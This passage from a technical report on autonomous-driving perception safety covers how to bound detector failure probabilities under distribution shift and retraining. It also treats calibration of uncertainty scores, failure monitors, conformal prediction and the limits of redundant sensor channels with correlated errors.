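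A change of conditions can also invalidate a guarantee about misses. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's confidence threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Separate thresholds for night scenes restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The original guarantee relied on the images used to set the threshold being interchangeable with those seen later. When they are not, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the two sets differ, and that difference is unknown in practice.

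Location affects performance even in good weather. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined NAVSIM, a benchmark for networks that plan a path directly from sensor data, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller trained new copies of three such networks on data geographically separate from the test data, then compared them with the originals on scenes that were in neither training set. The new copies scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100, while a network without sensor input scored only 1.5 points lower. For two of the three, the share of scenes with a score of zero roughly doubled.

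The networks had apparently memorised places. Almost all of the difference came from streets that a training drive had passed along, and the original networks predicted roads that no camera could see. Löwens and colleagues had earlier left one city out of the training data and found no loss, but they used partly re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated this on recorded scenes with two other networks, both networks lost about 11 points in that city and less than one elsewhere. A claim about all of Germany therefore needs test locations far from the training routes, though a test on familiar streets can support a claim about those streets.

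Changes in conditions can improve accuracy. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detection improved as snowfall increased. Falling snow added noise, but the sensor recorded more points on each vehicle, perhaps because settled snow reflects laser light more evenly. The effect of different equipment is harder to isolate. The survey *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026) reports substantial losses when detectors move between countries, and attributes them partly to differences in object sizes, sensors and road layout.

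The effects vary too widely for a team to take a percentage from the literature and apply it to its own failure probability. Benchmark scores are also too coarse for this purpose. If a detector's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1% of encounters, its score may barely change even though the detector fails eleven times as often. The team needs test encounters from the new conditions, and until it has them, it can defend only the worst-case value of 1.

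### Carrying evidence over to a retrained network

Retraining can change a network's response to any input, so the old failure probability does not automatically apply to the new version. The monitor's detection rate does not either, because the new network may fail on different images. Three estimates remain valid because they do not depend on the network: how often the car meets stop signs, how often it leaves the domain and how many labels are wrong.

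The simplest option is to run the new version on the old recorded test set, which requires little more than computing time. This is sound only if the developers have not used the test set to guide their changes. They must also check where the new training data come from. If those data include thousands of scenes that the fleet has since recorded on the test streets, the new version may have memorised those places, even if it was not trained on any of the test images.

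A second option is to compare the two versions directly. If the new version fails in an encounter, either the old one fails too, or the old one succeeds and the two disagree. Therefore

> failure probability of the new version ≤ failure probability of the old version + probability that only the new version fails

Bazinet and colleagues used the same reasoning to extend a bound from one network to another. Suppose the 97.5% upper bound on the old version's failure probability is 0.0008. The team then runs the old and new versions on 30,000 fresh, randomly chosen encounters and finds none in which the old version detected the object and the new one missed it. The 97.5% upper bound on the probability of such a case is 3.69 / 30,000, or about 0.0001. The two bounds add up to about 0.0009, so the new version's failure probability is below 0.001 with 95% confidence.

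People have to examine only the disagreements, so the team can use unlabelled driving data. Developers often collect such data in *shadow mode*, in which the new version processes sensor data in cars on the road without controlling the cars. They can therefore test the network in a realistic mix of conditions without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

The bound this comparison gives for the new version can never be lower than the old version's bound, even if retraining removed most of the failures. The comparison works only if the old bound is somewhat below the target and the two versions rarely disagree. Changing the camera or its mounting position usually rules it out, because the old version's bound applies to images from the old camera setup. The conservative Bayesian method described earlier can also carry over evidence from a whole vehicle's record, but it needs a prior belief that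 the update did no harm.

### What field data can confirm or overturn

The claim can stop being valid even if the network stays the same. Kläs and colleagues treat the share of use outside the domain as growing over time, because new buildings, road users and sign designs appear. Suppose a component's test bound is 0.0012 and the target is 0.002. The share can then be at most 0.0008. If it starts at 0.0005 and grows by 0.0001 a year, the claim holds for three years.

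Reviewers can check that forecast on randomly chosen fleet images, the same way they bound the weight of situations missing from a list. Images that the car uploads only when it detects something unusual cannot provide such a bound, because nobody knows how many unusual situations it missed.

The same problem makes it easier for field data to overturn a claim than to confirm it. If the failure probability is at most 0.001, a fleet should have no more than about ten failures in 10,000 encounters. Twenty or more would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time, so a team that sees 20 has good reason to withdraw the claim, even if it overlooked others. (A team that checks every month needs a stricter threshold, as in any test with several looks.)

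An absence of reported failures is weaker evidence. If the fleet records only a share *r* of its failures, and it reports none in *n* encounters, the 95% bound is

> 3 / (*r* × *n*)

With 30,000 encounters and complete records, the bound is 0.0001. If the records include only one failure in five, it is 0.0005. Shadow mode tends to have a low *r*, since it reveals a miss only when the other version, another sensor or the driver responds to the object. To estimate *r*, people have to review a random sample of ordinary driving, including hours when nothing seemed to go wrong.

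## Using the uncertainty a model reports about its outputs

A car can respond to a perception error only if something detects the error in time. The network itself could provide a warning, because each box a detector draws has a score between 0 and 1. If wrong outputs reliably had low scores, the car could slow down whenever a score dropped. How well this works depends on how the network computes the score and on whether it detects the object, since a missed object has no box and therefore no score.

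### Scores from a single network

A network that classifies images computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into positive scores that add up to 1:

> score for class *k* = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ), summed over all classes *j*

The softmax function converts logits of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "post" into scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Many detectors instead apply the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), to each class's logit *z* separately, so their scores need not add up to 1.

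Neither formula depends on how often the network is right, even though the scores look like probabilities. Training rewards a high score for the labelled class. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) explains that this pushes scores towards 0 or 1 and tends to make networks overconfident.

For the position of a box, a network can predict a variance σ² along with each coordinate. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, train detectors to do this by minimising

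> loss = (predicted position − true position)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A larger σ² reduces the first term and increases the second. For an error of 0.5 metres, the loss is lowest when σ is also 0.5 metres, so the network learns to predict roughly how large its errors are on each kind of input. It learns this from the training images, where its errors may be smaller than on the road.

### Averaging over many networks

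Training produces one set of internal numbers, or weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a probability distribution over the weights *w*. It starts from a prior, which the training data *D* turn into a posterior. The prediction *y* for an input *x* is then an average over that posterior:

> *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w* ≈ (1/*M*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*ₘ)

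Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a large network, so engineers average over *M* approximate samples. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained from different random starting points.

The samples also make it possible to split the uncertainty. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For two possible outcomes it is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0 at certainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of two parts:

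> total = average entropy of the separate predictions + the remainder due to disagreement

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The table shows three invented cases with four networks.

| Object | Scores for "pedestrian" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark smudge at 80 metres | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
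| Pedestrian whom all four overlook | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the last row, both kinds of uncertainty are low, but the answer is wrong. The four networks learned from the same images, so they can all make the same mistake.

For positions, the total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted positions. If three networks place a pedestrian at 20.0, 20.3 and 20.6 metres, each with a σ of 0.2 metres, the two parts are 0.04 and 0.06 square metres, and the combined σ is about 0.32 metres.

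### Why the network's posterior does not bound its failure probability

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights, whereas the Bayesian methods described earlier produce one over the failure probability. The network's prior is usually a distribution over millions of weights, chosen for mathematical convenience, and does not encode a belief about how often the car will miss a pedestrian.

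If the network's average score for its chosen answer is 0.999, the implied error rate is one in 1,000. That rate is right only if the scores match the network's actual accuracy on the road, which needs testing. More training data will narrow the posterior even if all of the images show dry weather or the labellers kept overlooking the same kind of person. Czarnecki and Salay count model uncertainty as only one of seven factors in perceptual uncertainty. The others are vague concepts, gaps in the development data, hard scenes, sensor limits, labelling errors and differences between development and use.

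An assessor still needs failure counts from labelled tests and a prior on the failure probability itself to calculate a credible bound, as with any other network.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

To measure calibration, testers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the weighted average gap:

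> calibration error = Σ (share of detections in the bin) × |average score − share correct|

Suppose 600 detections have an average score of 0.90 and 510 of them (85%) are correct, while another 400 have an average score of 0.60 and 260 (65%) are correct. Both gaps are 0.05, so the calibration error is 5%. Over all 1,000 detections, the average score is 0.78 and 77% are correct, so without the bins the scores would look almost perfectly calibrated.

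A low calibration error does not make a score useful for finding errors. A detector that gave every detection a score of 0.77 would be perfectly calibrated if 77% of them were correct, but its scores would not distinguish the wrong detections from the correct ones.

*Temperature scaling* is the simplest correction. Developers divide every logit by one number *T*, which they choose using labelled images that the network did not train on. With *T* = 1.5, a sigmoid score of 0.95 becomes 0.88. The order of the scores stays the same, so a wrong detection that scored higher than a correct one still scores higher. A more flexible method, *isotonic regression*, fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies.

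### How scores behave in driving tests

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes. They then repeated the test on artificially degraded sensor data, with ten kinds of corruption at three severity levels. The table gives the calibration error, averaged over the object classes. The last three rows use a separate correction for each class.

| Method | Camera | Camera, degraded | Lidar | Lidar, degraded |
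|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, six runs | 9.5% | – | 16.5% | – |
| Ensemble of six networks | 9.1% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Dropout and the ensemble did no better than the uncorrected network, and both reduced detection accuracy. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the step that merges the boxes from several runs, because it often combined neighbouring small objects into one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that boxes are hard to combine than that ensembles work poorly in general.

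The corrections worked well on familiar data, but the error of isotonic regression for lidar rose almost fourfold on degraded data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in new domains, explains why this is hard to fix. Temperature scaling and similar methods need labelled data from the same distribution, and when conditions change, a detector can become overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. The method in the last row of the table adapts the correction to each input by measuring how closely a detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. It helped only a little on degraded data. It helped more when the team calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

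Even the best of these figures, an average gap of 1.8%, is coarse for a safety argument, because it is 18 times a failure limit of 0.001 (0.1%). The standard for a correct detection is also generous, since nuScenes accepts a box whose centre is up to two metres from the true one. When Beemelmanns and colleagues gave less credit for poorly placed boxes, the camera detector's calibration error was 27.2%, and isotonic regression reduced it only to 22.9%.

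The predicted variances did better on positions. The measure here is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, such as the difference between 90% and the share of 90% intervals that contain the true centre. The gap was 4.4% for the camera detector and 1.7% after temperature scaling, compared with 28.9% for the ensemble. On degraded data, the gap after scaling rose to 3.8%. All of these figures cover only detections that matched a real object, so they exclude objects that the detector missed.

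### Missed objects

If a detector never proposes a box for a pedestrian, there is no score to check, and the scores of other boxes in the frame are a poor guide to whether it missed someone. *TRIM* tested this on 6,019 lidar frames, of which 918 contained at least one missed road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. It measured the chance that a random frame with a miss looks more suspicious than a random frame without one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Using the detector's highest score in each frame gave only 0.436, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the highest score.

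The best monitor in the paper, which tracks the detector's internal activity over four frames, scored 0.704, a modest result given its false alarms.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | more than 90% |

At the 50% setting, almost three out of four alarms would be false. *TRIM* presents the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

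Monitors also differ in the labels they learn from. Earlier monitors learned to predict a frame's average precision, but *LFA* (2026) points out that averaging over classes can hide a single missed object. Like *TRIM*, *LFA* labels a frame as an error if the detector missed any object.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report a much stronger result for detecting people in everyday photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision network and rejects an image when the two diverge. With a threshold that rejects 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone, the share of people detected in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. Methods that only flag unfamiliar images reached about 65%, because most misses occurred in ordinary-looking scenes.

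In rain, snow and fog, the same threshold raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unusual kinds of image, including weather and cartoons, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its own results contradict this. Part of the gain on ordinary photographs may come from rejecting crowded images, where a miss is more likely. The false alarm rate is per image, so at ten images per second, a rate of 5% would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average.

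Another approach is to estimate the probability that a region is empty. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, but multiplying its pixel scores gives an absurdly low probability for the whole region. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 99.9% score for "road", the product is only 37%. The multiplication treats neighbouring pixels as independent, although they usually show the same surface.

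Riedlinger and colleagues train a network to predict the density of object centres across the image. If the expected number of centres in a region is μ, the probability of finding none is e^(−μ), or about 95% for μ = 0.05. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) had already used this model, a Poisson point process, to represent objects that a detector misses. The calibration errors on Cityscapes street scenes, for random regions of 1,000 pixels, were as follows.

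| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Multiplied pixel scores, three segmentation networks | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| Two standard detectors | 0.99 |
| Density model, region contains no object centre | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| Density model, region touches no object's box | 0.07 to 0.11 |

The error of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks. The detectors can have an error of 0.99 only if at least 99% of the regions contained no centre, so a model that always output "99% empty" would have an error of at most 0.01. A region without a centre can also still be occupied, for example by the side of a lorry. The last row is the relevant one for driving, and its stated probabilities are wrong by 7 to 11 percentage points on average. The approach does at least give a probability for places where the detector drew no box.

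### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction as two methods that can add a statistical guarantee from outside the model. Kläs and Sembach introduced the *uncertainty wrapper* in 2019. It treats the network as a black box and does not use the network's own score.

1. Developers list conditions that make an input difficult and that the car can recognise while driving, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
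2. An algorithm builds a decision tree that uses these conditions to divide the training cases into groups with similar failure rates.
3. The team runs the network on new labelled cases and counts the failures in each group. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) requires these cases to be representative of actual use and to have played no part in building the tree.
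4. The team calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure probability of each group.
5. During driving, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current input and outputs its bound. A separate part adds the chance that the car has left its domain.

The result is a short list of conditions and failure probabilities that an expert can read and question. Its precision depends on the size of the groups. At 99.9% confidence, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3.4% for a group of 200 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 0.72% requires at least 956 such cases.

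Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested wrappers on images of German traffic signs. The images were recorded as cars approached a sign, and the researchers added realistic rain, haze, dirt and other defects. The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

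If the errors were independent, the model would misclassify all ten images about once in 100 billion approaches. Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the uncertainties of successive images gave highly overconfident estimates, because dirt or haze affects all of them. Taking the highest uncertainty in the series was safe but too pessimistic to be useful. Their extended wrapper gives the decision tree facts about the series, such as how many images' classifications match the vote. It assigned its lowest uncertainty bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, to 65.9% of cases. A wrapper that used single images assigned its lowest bound to a little over half as many cases, and that bound was more than twice as high.

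These bounds are probably too low. The calibration data came from only 392 recorded approaches, which the team reused 28 times each with different artificial weather. If each approach counts as one trial, even a flawless result could not support a bound below 1.7% at that confidence. Each group's bound also has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over the tree.

### Split conformal prediction

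Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to an output instead of estimating its failure probability. The version for a finished network, *split conformal prediction*, works like this for box positions:

1. The team chooses an acceptable error level α, such as 0.05.
2. It runs the detector on *n* new labelled cases. For each one, it records the smallest margin in pixels that would make the predicted box cover the whole object.
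3. It sorts these margins and takes the one at position

> *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and α = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest margin.

4. In use, the car enlarges every predicted box by that margin.

The enlarged box then covers the object with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only that the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. The new case's margin is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1, so it is among the *k* smallest with probability at least *k* / (*n* + 1). The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, although an inaccurate network will need very large margins.

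The position *k* cannot be greater than *n*, which requires

> *n* ≥ 1/α − 1

An error level of 0.05 needs at least 19 cases, 0.001 needs 999, and 10⁻⁶ needs 999,999. With fewer cases, the only valid box is the entire image.

The conformal method needs fewer cases than the classical test, which needs 2,995 flawless encounters for a limit of 0.001, but its guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn. With 999 cases and α = 0.001, the margin is the largest one observed, and there is a 37% chance that boxes with this margin fail more often than once in 1,000. To be 95% confident that they do not, the team needs 2,995 cases, the same number as in the classical test.

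The guarantee is also an average over inputs. With α = 0.05, a detector could meet it while failing in 1% of clear-weather cases and 41% of fog cases, if fog made up a tenth of the total. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee the error level for every individual input without further assumptions. A team can calibrate separately for fog if it has enough fog cases.

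Road data can easily violate exchangeability. A thousand frames from one afternoon are not exchangeable with a frame from next winter, and the thresholds that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days allowed too many misses at night. A calibration set with one randomly chosen case from each drive comes much closer to satisfying the assumption than one that includes every frame.

### Conformal risk control for detectors

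Covering a box either succeeds or fails, but a detector can also find three of four pedestrians. *Conformal risk control* handles such partial failures. Each image *i* has a loss *L*ᵢ(λ) between 0 and some maximum *B*, for example the share of objects that the detector misses. The setting λ makes the output more cautious as it increases, and the loss must never increase with it. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

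> [*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The extra *B* allows for the largest possible loss on the next image. The expected loss on that image is then at most α, if α is at least *B* / (*n* + 1). For *B* = 1, this condition requires the same minimum number of cases as before.

Suppose a team has 2,500 calibration images and wants the detector to miss, on average, at most 2% of the pedestrians in an image. The team lowers the score threshold until the fractions of pedestrians missed in each image add up to no more than 0.02 × 2,501 − 1, or about 49. For a target of 0.1%, the total must be no more than about 1.5, and a target of 0.01% is impossible with so few images.

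A detector's settings depend on each other, because lowering the score threshold adds boxes that also need margins. Andéol and colleagues therefore set the threshold first, then the margins and class labels. They split the total error allowance between position and class, for example 5% each for 10% overall. They tested this on everyday photographs, with 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing, and the combined error was at most 10% in the results they highlight.

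The number and size of the boxes the detector had to output depended on how an error was defined. To have at least as many boxes as real objects in 98% of images, it had to output 26.4 boxes per image on average. A milder loss, which counts the share of boxes lacking, required 18.9. Neither loss depends on where the boxes are, so they could all be in the wrong place. To account for errors in position, the boxes had to grow by a factor of 1.58 on the paper's size measure when each had to contain the whole object, but by only 1.06 when a box got partial credit for covering most of the object's area.

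The method cannot recover an object that the detector never proposes, because the proof requires the loss to reach zero at the most cautious setting. If the detector produces no box, at any score, for 1% of pedestrians, no threshold can bring the average share of missed pedestrians below 1%. A poor choice of loss can hide this problem. Andéol and colleagues pair each real object with the nearest predicted box, even if several objects share the same box. An overlooked pedestrian beside a parked car can then count as covered once the margin around the car's box is wide enough.

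### Acting on a score

An uncertainty score makes a car safer only if the car acts on it. Kläs and colleagues list several responses to a suspected failure: switching to a simpler, verified algorithm, slowing down, asking the driver to take over, and bringing the car to a safe stop.

Each response has a cost, so somebody has to decide how much suspicion is enough. If *u* is the probability that the output is wrong, acting is worthwhile when

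> *u* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of an ignored failure)

If ignoring a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should act whenever *u* is above about 0.001. This rule requires scores accurate enough to distinguish 0.001 from 0.002, and the scores from the detectors in the nuScenes test are far less accurate than that. A more practical method is to try different thresholds on labelled data and count the ignored failures and false alarms at each one. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) proposes an algorithm that chooses the threshold according to how bad each outcome is. It assumes that uncertainty and errors match only imperfectly.

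A hypothetical detector fails in 100 of 100,000 encounters, and its monitor can be set to either of two thresholds. In this example, every failure without an alarm leads to a crash, and the car brakes hard at every alarm.

| | Cautious threshold | Tolerant threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Failures without a warning | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 19,980 (20%) | 999 (1%) |
| Crashes if one false alarm in 1,000 causes one | 30 | 51 |
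| Crashes if one false alarm in 200 causes one | 110 | 55 |

The better threshold depends on how dangerous an unnecessary stop is, and a detector test does not measure that danger. If the car has one encounter per kilometre, it would brake unnecessarily every five kilometres at the cautious threshold. Braking gently would make these false alarms easier to tolerate, but it may not prevent a crash when the alarm is real.

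A correct warning must also come early enough for the vehicle to brake. *TRIM* tried to predict misses in advance with a slightly weaker version of its monitor. This version scored 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.668 for two and a half seconds ahead. Some of its success at predicting ahead may come from misses that had already begun and continued.

The safety argument should use the monitor's measured performance in encounters, not its scores. The team fixes the threshold first, then runs the detector and monitor together on new encounters and counts the failures that had no timely warning. As in the stop-sign example, a single bound on these failures is tighter than the product of separate bounds for the detector and the monitor. The same test should count false alarms against a separate limit. If the team later changes the threshold because the car brakes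 too often, the team needs to repeat the test on new encounters.

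## Relying on redundant sensors and networks

A runtime monitor has to identify a network's errors. Developers can instead give the car a second way to detect the same object, which only has to work when the first fails. Each *channel* consists of one or more sensors with their own network and can trigger the brakes by itself. If channels rarely fail together, a few moderately reliable ones make a very reliable system, and each needs only a moderate amount of testing.

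### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss an object in one of 10,000 encounters, and the car hits the object only if both miss it. Then

> joint failure probability = probability that the camera channel fails × probability that the lidar channel fails when the camera channel does

If the failures are independent, the last factor is 10⁻⁴, and the two channels fail together once in 10⁸ encounters. Testing the pair directly against a limit of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million flawless encounters. Testing each channel against a limit of 10⁻⁴, at 97.5% confidence, takes about 36,900 flawless encounters, and the same drives can be used to test both.

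But if the lidar channel fails in 10% of the cases where the camera channel does, the joint failure probability is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher, and both channels would still pass their separate tests.

For two channels with the same failure probability *p*, and a correlation ρ between their failures,

> joint failure probability = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is much smaller than ρ, this is roughly ρ*p*. Berk and colleagues point out that the correlation is then practically the same as the probability that one channel fails when the other does. Even a correlation of 0.01 therefore limits the gain from a second channel to a factor of 100. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the effect on the low case of their labelling estimate, 1.5 trillion frames. Two independent networks would reduce it to 52 million frames, and three to 1.5 million. With a correlation of 0.01, two networks would still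 need 37 billion.

A car that brakes whenever either of two channels detects an object also brakes for every false detection from either channel. If each channel produces one false detection per 1,000 km, the car brakes needlessly about once every 500 km. With three or more channels, voting can limit both misses and false alarms.

### A majority vote among three sensors

Berk and colleagues extended their sensor example to three identical lidars or radars. The system fails when at least two of the three make a safety-relevant error in the same measurement cycle, which lasts 0.05 seconds. The target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour now applies to the whole system. The table shows how often each sensor may err, and how many error-free hours of testing it takes to show this with 95% probability. (The rows for 0.01 and 0.1 apply their formula to those values.)

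| Correlation between sensors | Errors allowed per sensor and hour | Test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 570,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 19.2 million |

If sensor errors were independent, each sensor could be allowed one dangerous error every 20 hours, and one working week of testing would be enough to check that rate. This depends on the errors almost never coinciding. If each sensor errs once in ten million hours, a correlation of 10⁻⁵ makes the system's error rate about seven million times higher than under independence. Berk and colleagues use this result to warn against assuming independence lightly.

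A correlation as low as 10⁻⁴ is hard to believe for identical sensors, because a gust of rain would affect three identical lidars at once.

The 0.05-second cycle also favours the system, because errors have little chance to coincide in such a short time, whereas a gust can cause errors for a few seconds. Suppose each error lasts for a time *d*, and errors start independently at a rate λ in each sensor. Two errors overlap if they start within *d* of each other, in either order. Three sensors form three pairs, so

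> system errors per hour = 3 × 2*d* × λ² = 6*d*λ²

If each error lasts two seconds, each sensor is allowed only about 0.0055 errors an hour, and the test takes 350 hours instead of 40. That is still manageable, so the length of the errors matters less than whether they have a common cause.

A later paper, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), uses a longer window of half a second and a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, applied separately to misses and false alarms. Each of three independent sensors is then allowed about 0.0015 errors per hour, a rate that takes on the order of 1,000 hours to demonstrate.

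Berk and colleagues add that redundancy sometimes disappears, for example when a camera works poorly at night or dirt covers a lidar. If one of the three sensors is unavailable and the car still needs two confirmations, it loses the object whenever either remaining sensor misses it. The system then misses objects about 0.003 times an hour, three million times the target. If the car accepts a single confirmation instead, it accepts phantoms as real just as often. Berk and colleagues suggest switching the automation off in such conditions, cleaning or lighting the sensors, or calculating separately for the share of time with only two sensors.

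### Networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of separately trained networks coincide. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on two datasets, one of handwritten letters and the other of small photographs (CIFAR-10). They varied whether the two networks learned from the same images or from separate halves of the data, whether one had an extra layer, and how they set the starting weights. They ran each combination ten times.

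| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same training images | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Error correlation, separate training images | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Average error rate, separate training images | 10% | 34% |

Separate training images reduced the correlation somewhat, while the extra layer and the starting weights made almost no difference. Even at a correlation of 0.58, when one network misread a letter, the other misread it about 62% of the time, compared with 10% if the networks were independent.

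The two networks' errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were most certain. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. The correlation was about 0.25 to 0.45 in the least certain group and practically 1 in the most certain group. Some of the confident shared errors may be due to wrong labels, which make correct predictions by both networks count as errors. Whatever the cause, comparing two such networks would seldom reveal a confident mistake.

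They also tried to train the networks to differ by adding a penalty when one repeated the other's wrong answer. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty gave a correlation of around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point. In an ordinary set of five networks, all five were wrong on about 4% of the letters. If their errors were independent, at a rate of 9% each, all five would be wrong on one letter in 170,000.

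Different views of the same object helped more. To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks three-dimensional digits, each network from a different angle. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, and training for independence brought no further benefit. However, each network now misread between 18% and 30% of the digits. All five were wrong together on about 3%, roughly thirty times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

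These are toy tasks, and the paper warns that its results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) reports similar results from a test closer to driving. It compared detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted the errors, both misses and false alarms, that every detector in a set made. One detector erred on 19.4% of objects. Five different detectors all erred on the same 4.4% of objects. When one detector used five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, it erred in all five views on 9.7%.

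The choice of detectors mattered as much as their number. Two versions of YOLO both erred on 14.5% of objects, whereas FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, both erred on 7.1%. Individual error rates in each pair averaged just under 20%, so when one YOLO network erred, the other did too about 77% of the time, compared with 36% for FCOS and SSD. Nagao and Machida assume that the car always picks the correct answer when the detectors disagree, so their figures are a best case.

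### Joint misses by camera and lidar

Using different sensors is more promising than running different networks on one image. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below is the product of the two detectors' separate miss rates.

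| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Part of the dependence in the last row arises because distant objects are hard for both detectors, but the dependence remains within every distance band. At less than 10 metres, the camera detector missed a third of the objects that the lidar detector missed. Both detectors work best at that range, yet it has the highest ratio of joint misses to the number expected under independence, about 1.8. This suggests that independence may be a poor assumption for detectors that rarely fail.

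The miss rates are far too high to represent a car's failure probability. They are per frame, and a detection counted only if its outline on the ground overlapped sufficiently with the true one, so a camera detection at slightly the wrong distance was a miss. Cao and colleagues used one main pair of detectors and did not analyse weather or false alarms. Their data do show that the sensors differ in what they detect. The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks, because small objects return few laser points.

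### The case for separate channels

The supplier Mobileye has built its automated driving system around this idea. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Mobileye describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validating each subsystem takes tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a system that merges data from all sensors before modelling the surroundings would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same calculation for two channels that each fail with probability *p*, giving a probability of *p*² that both fail.

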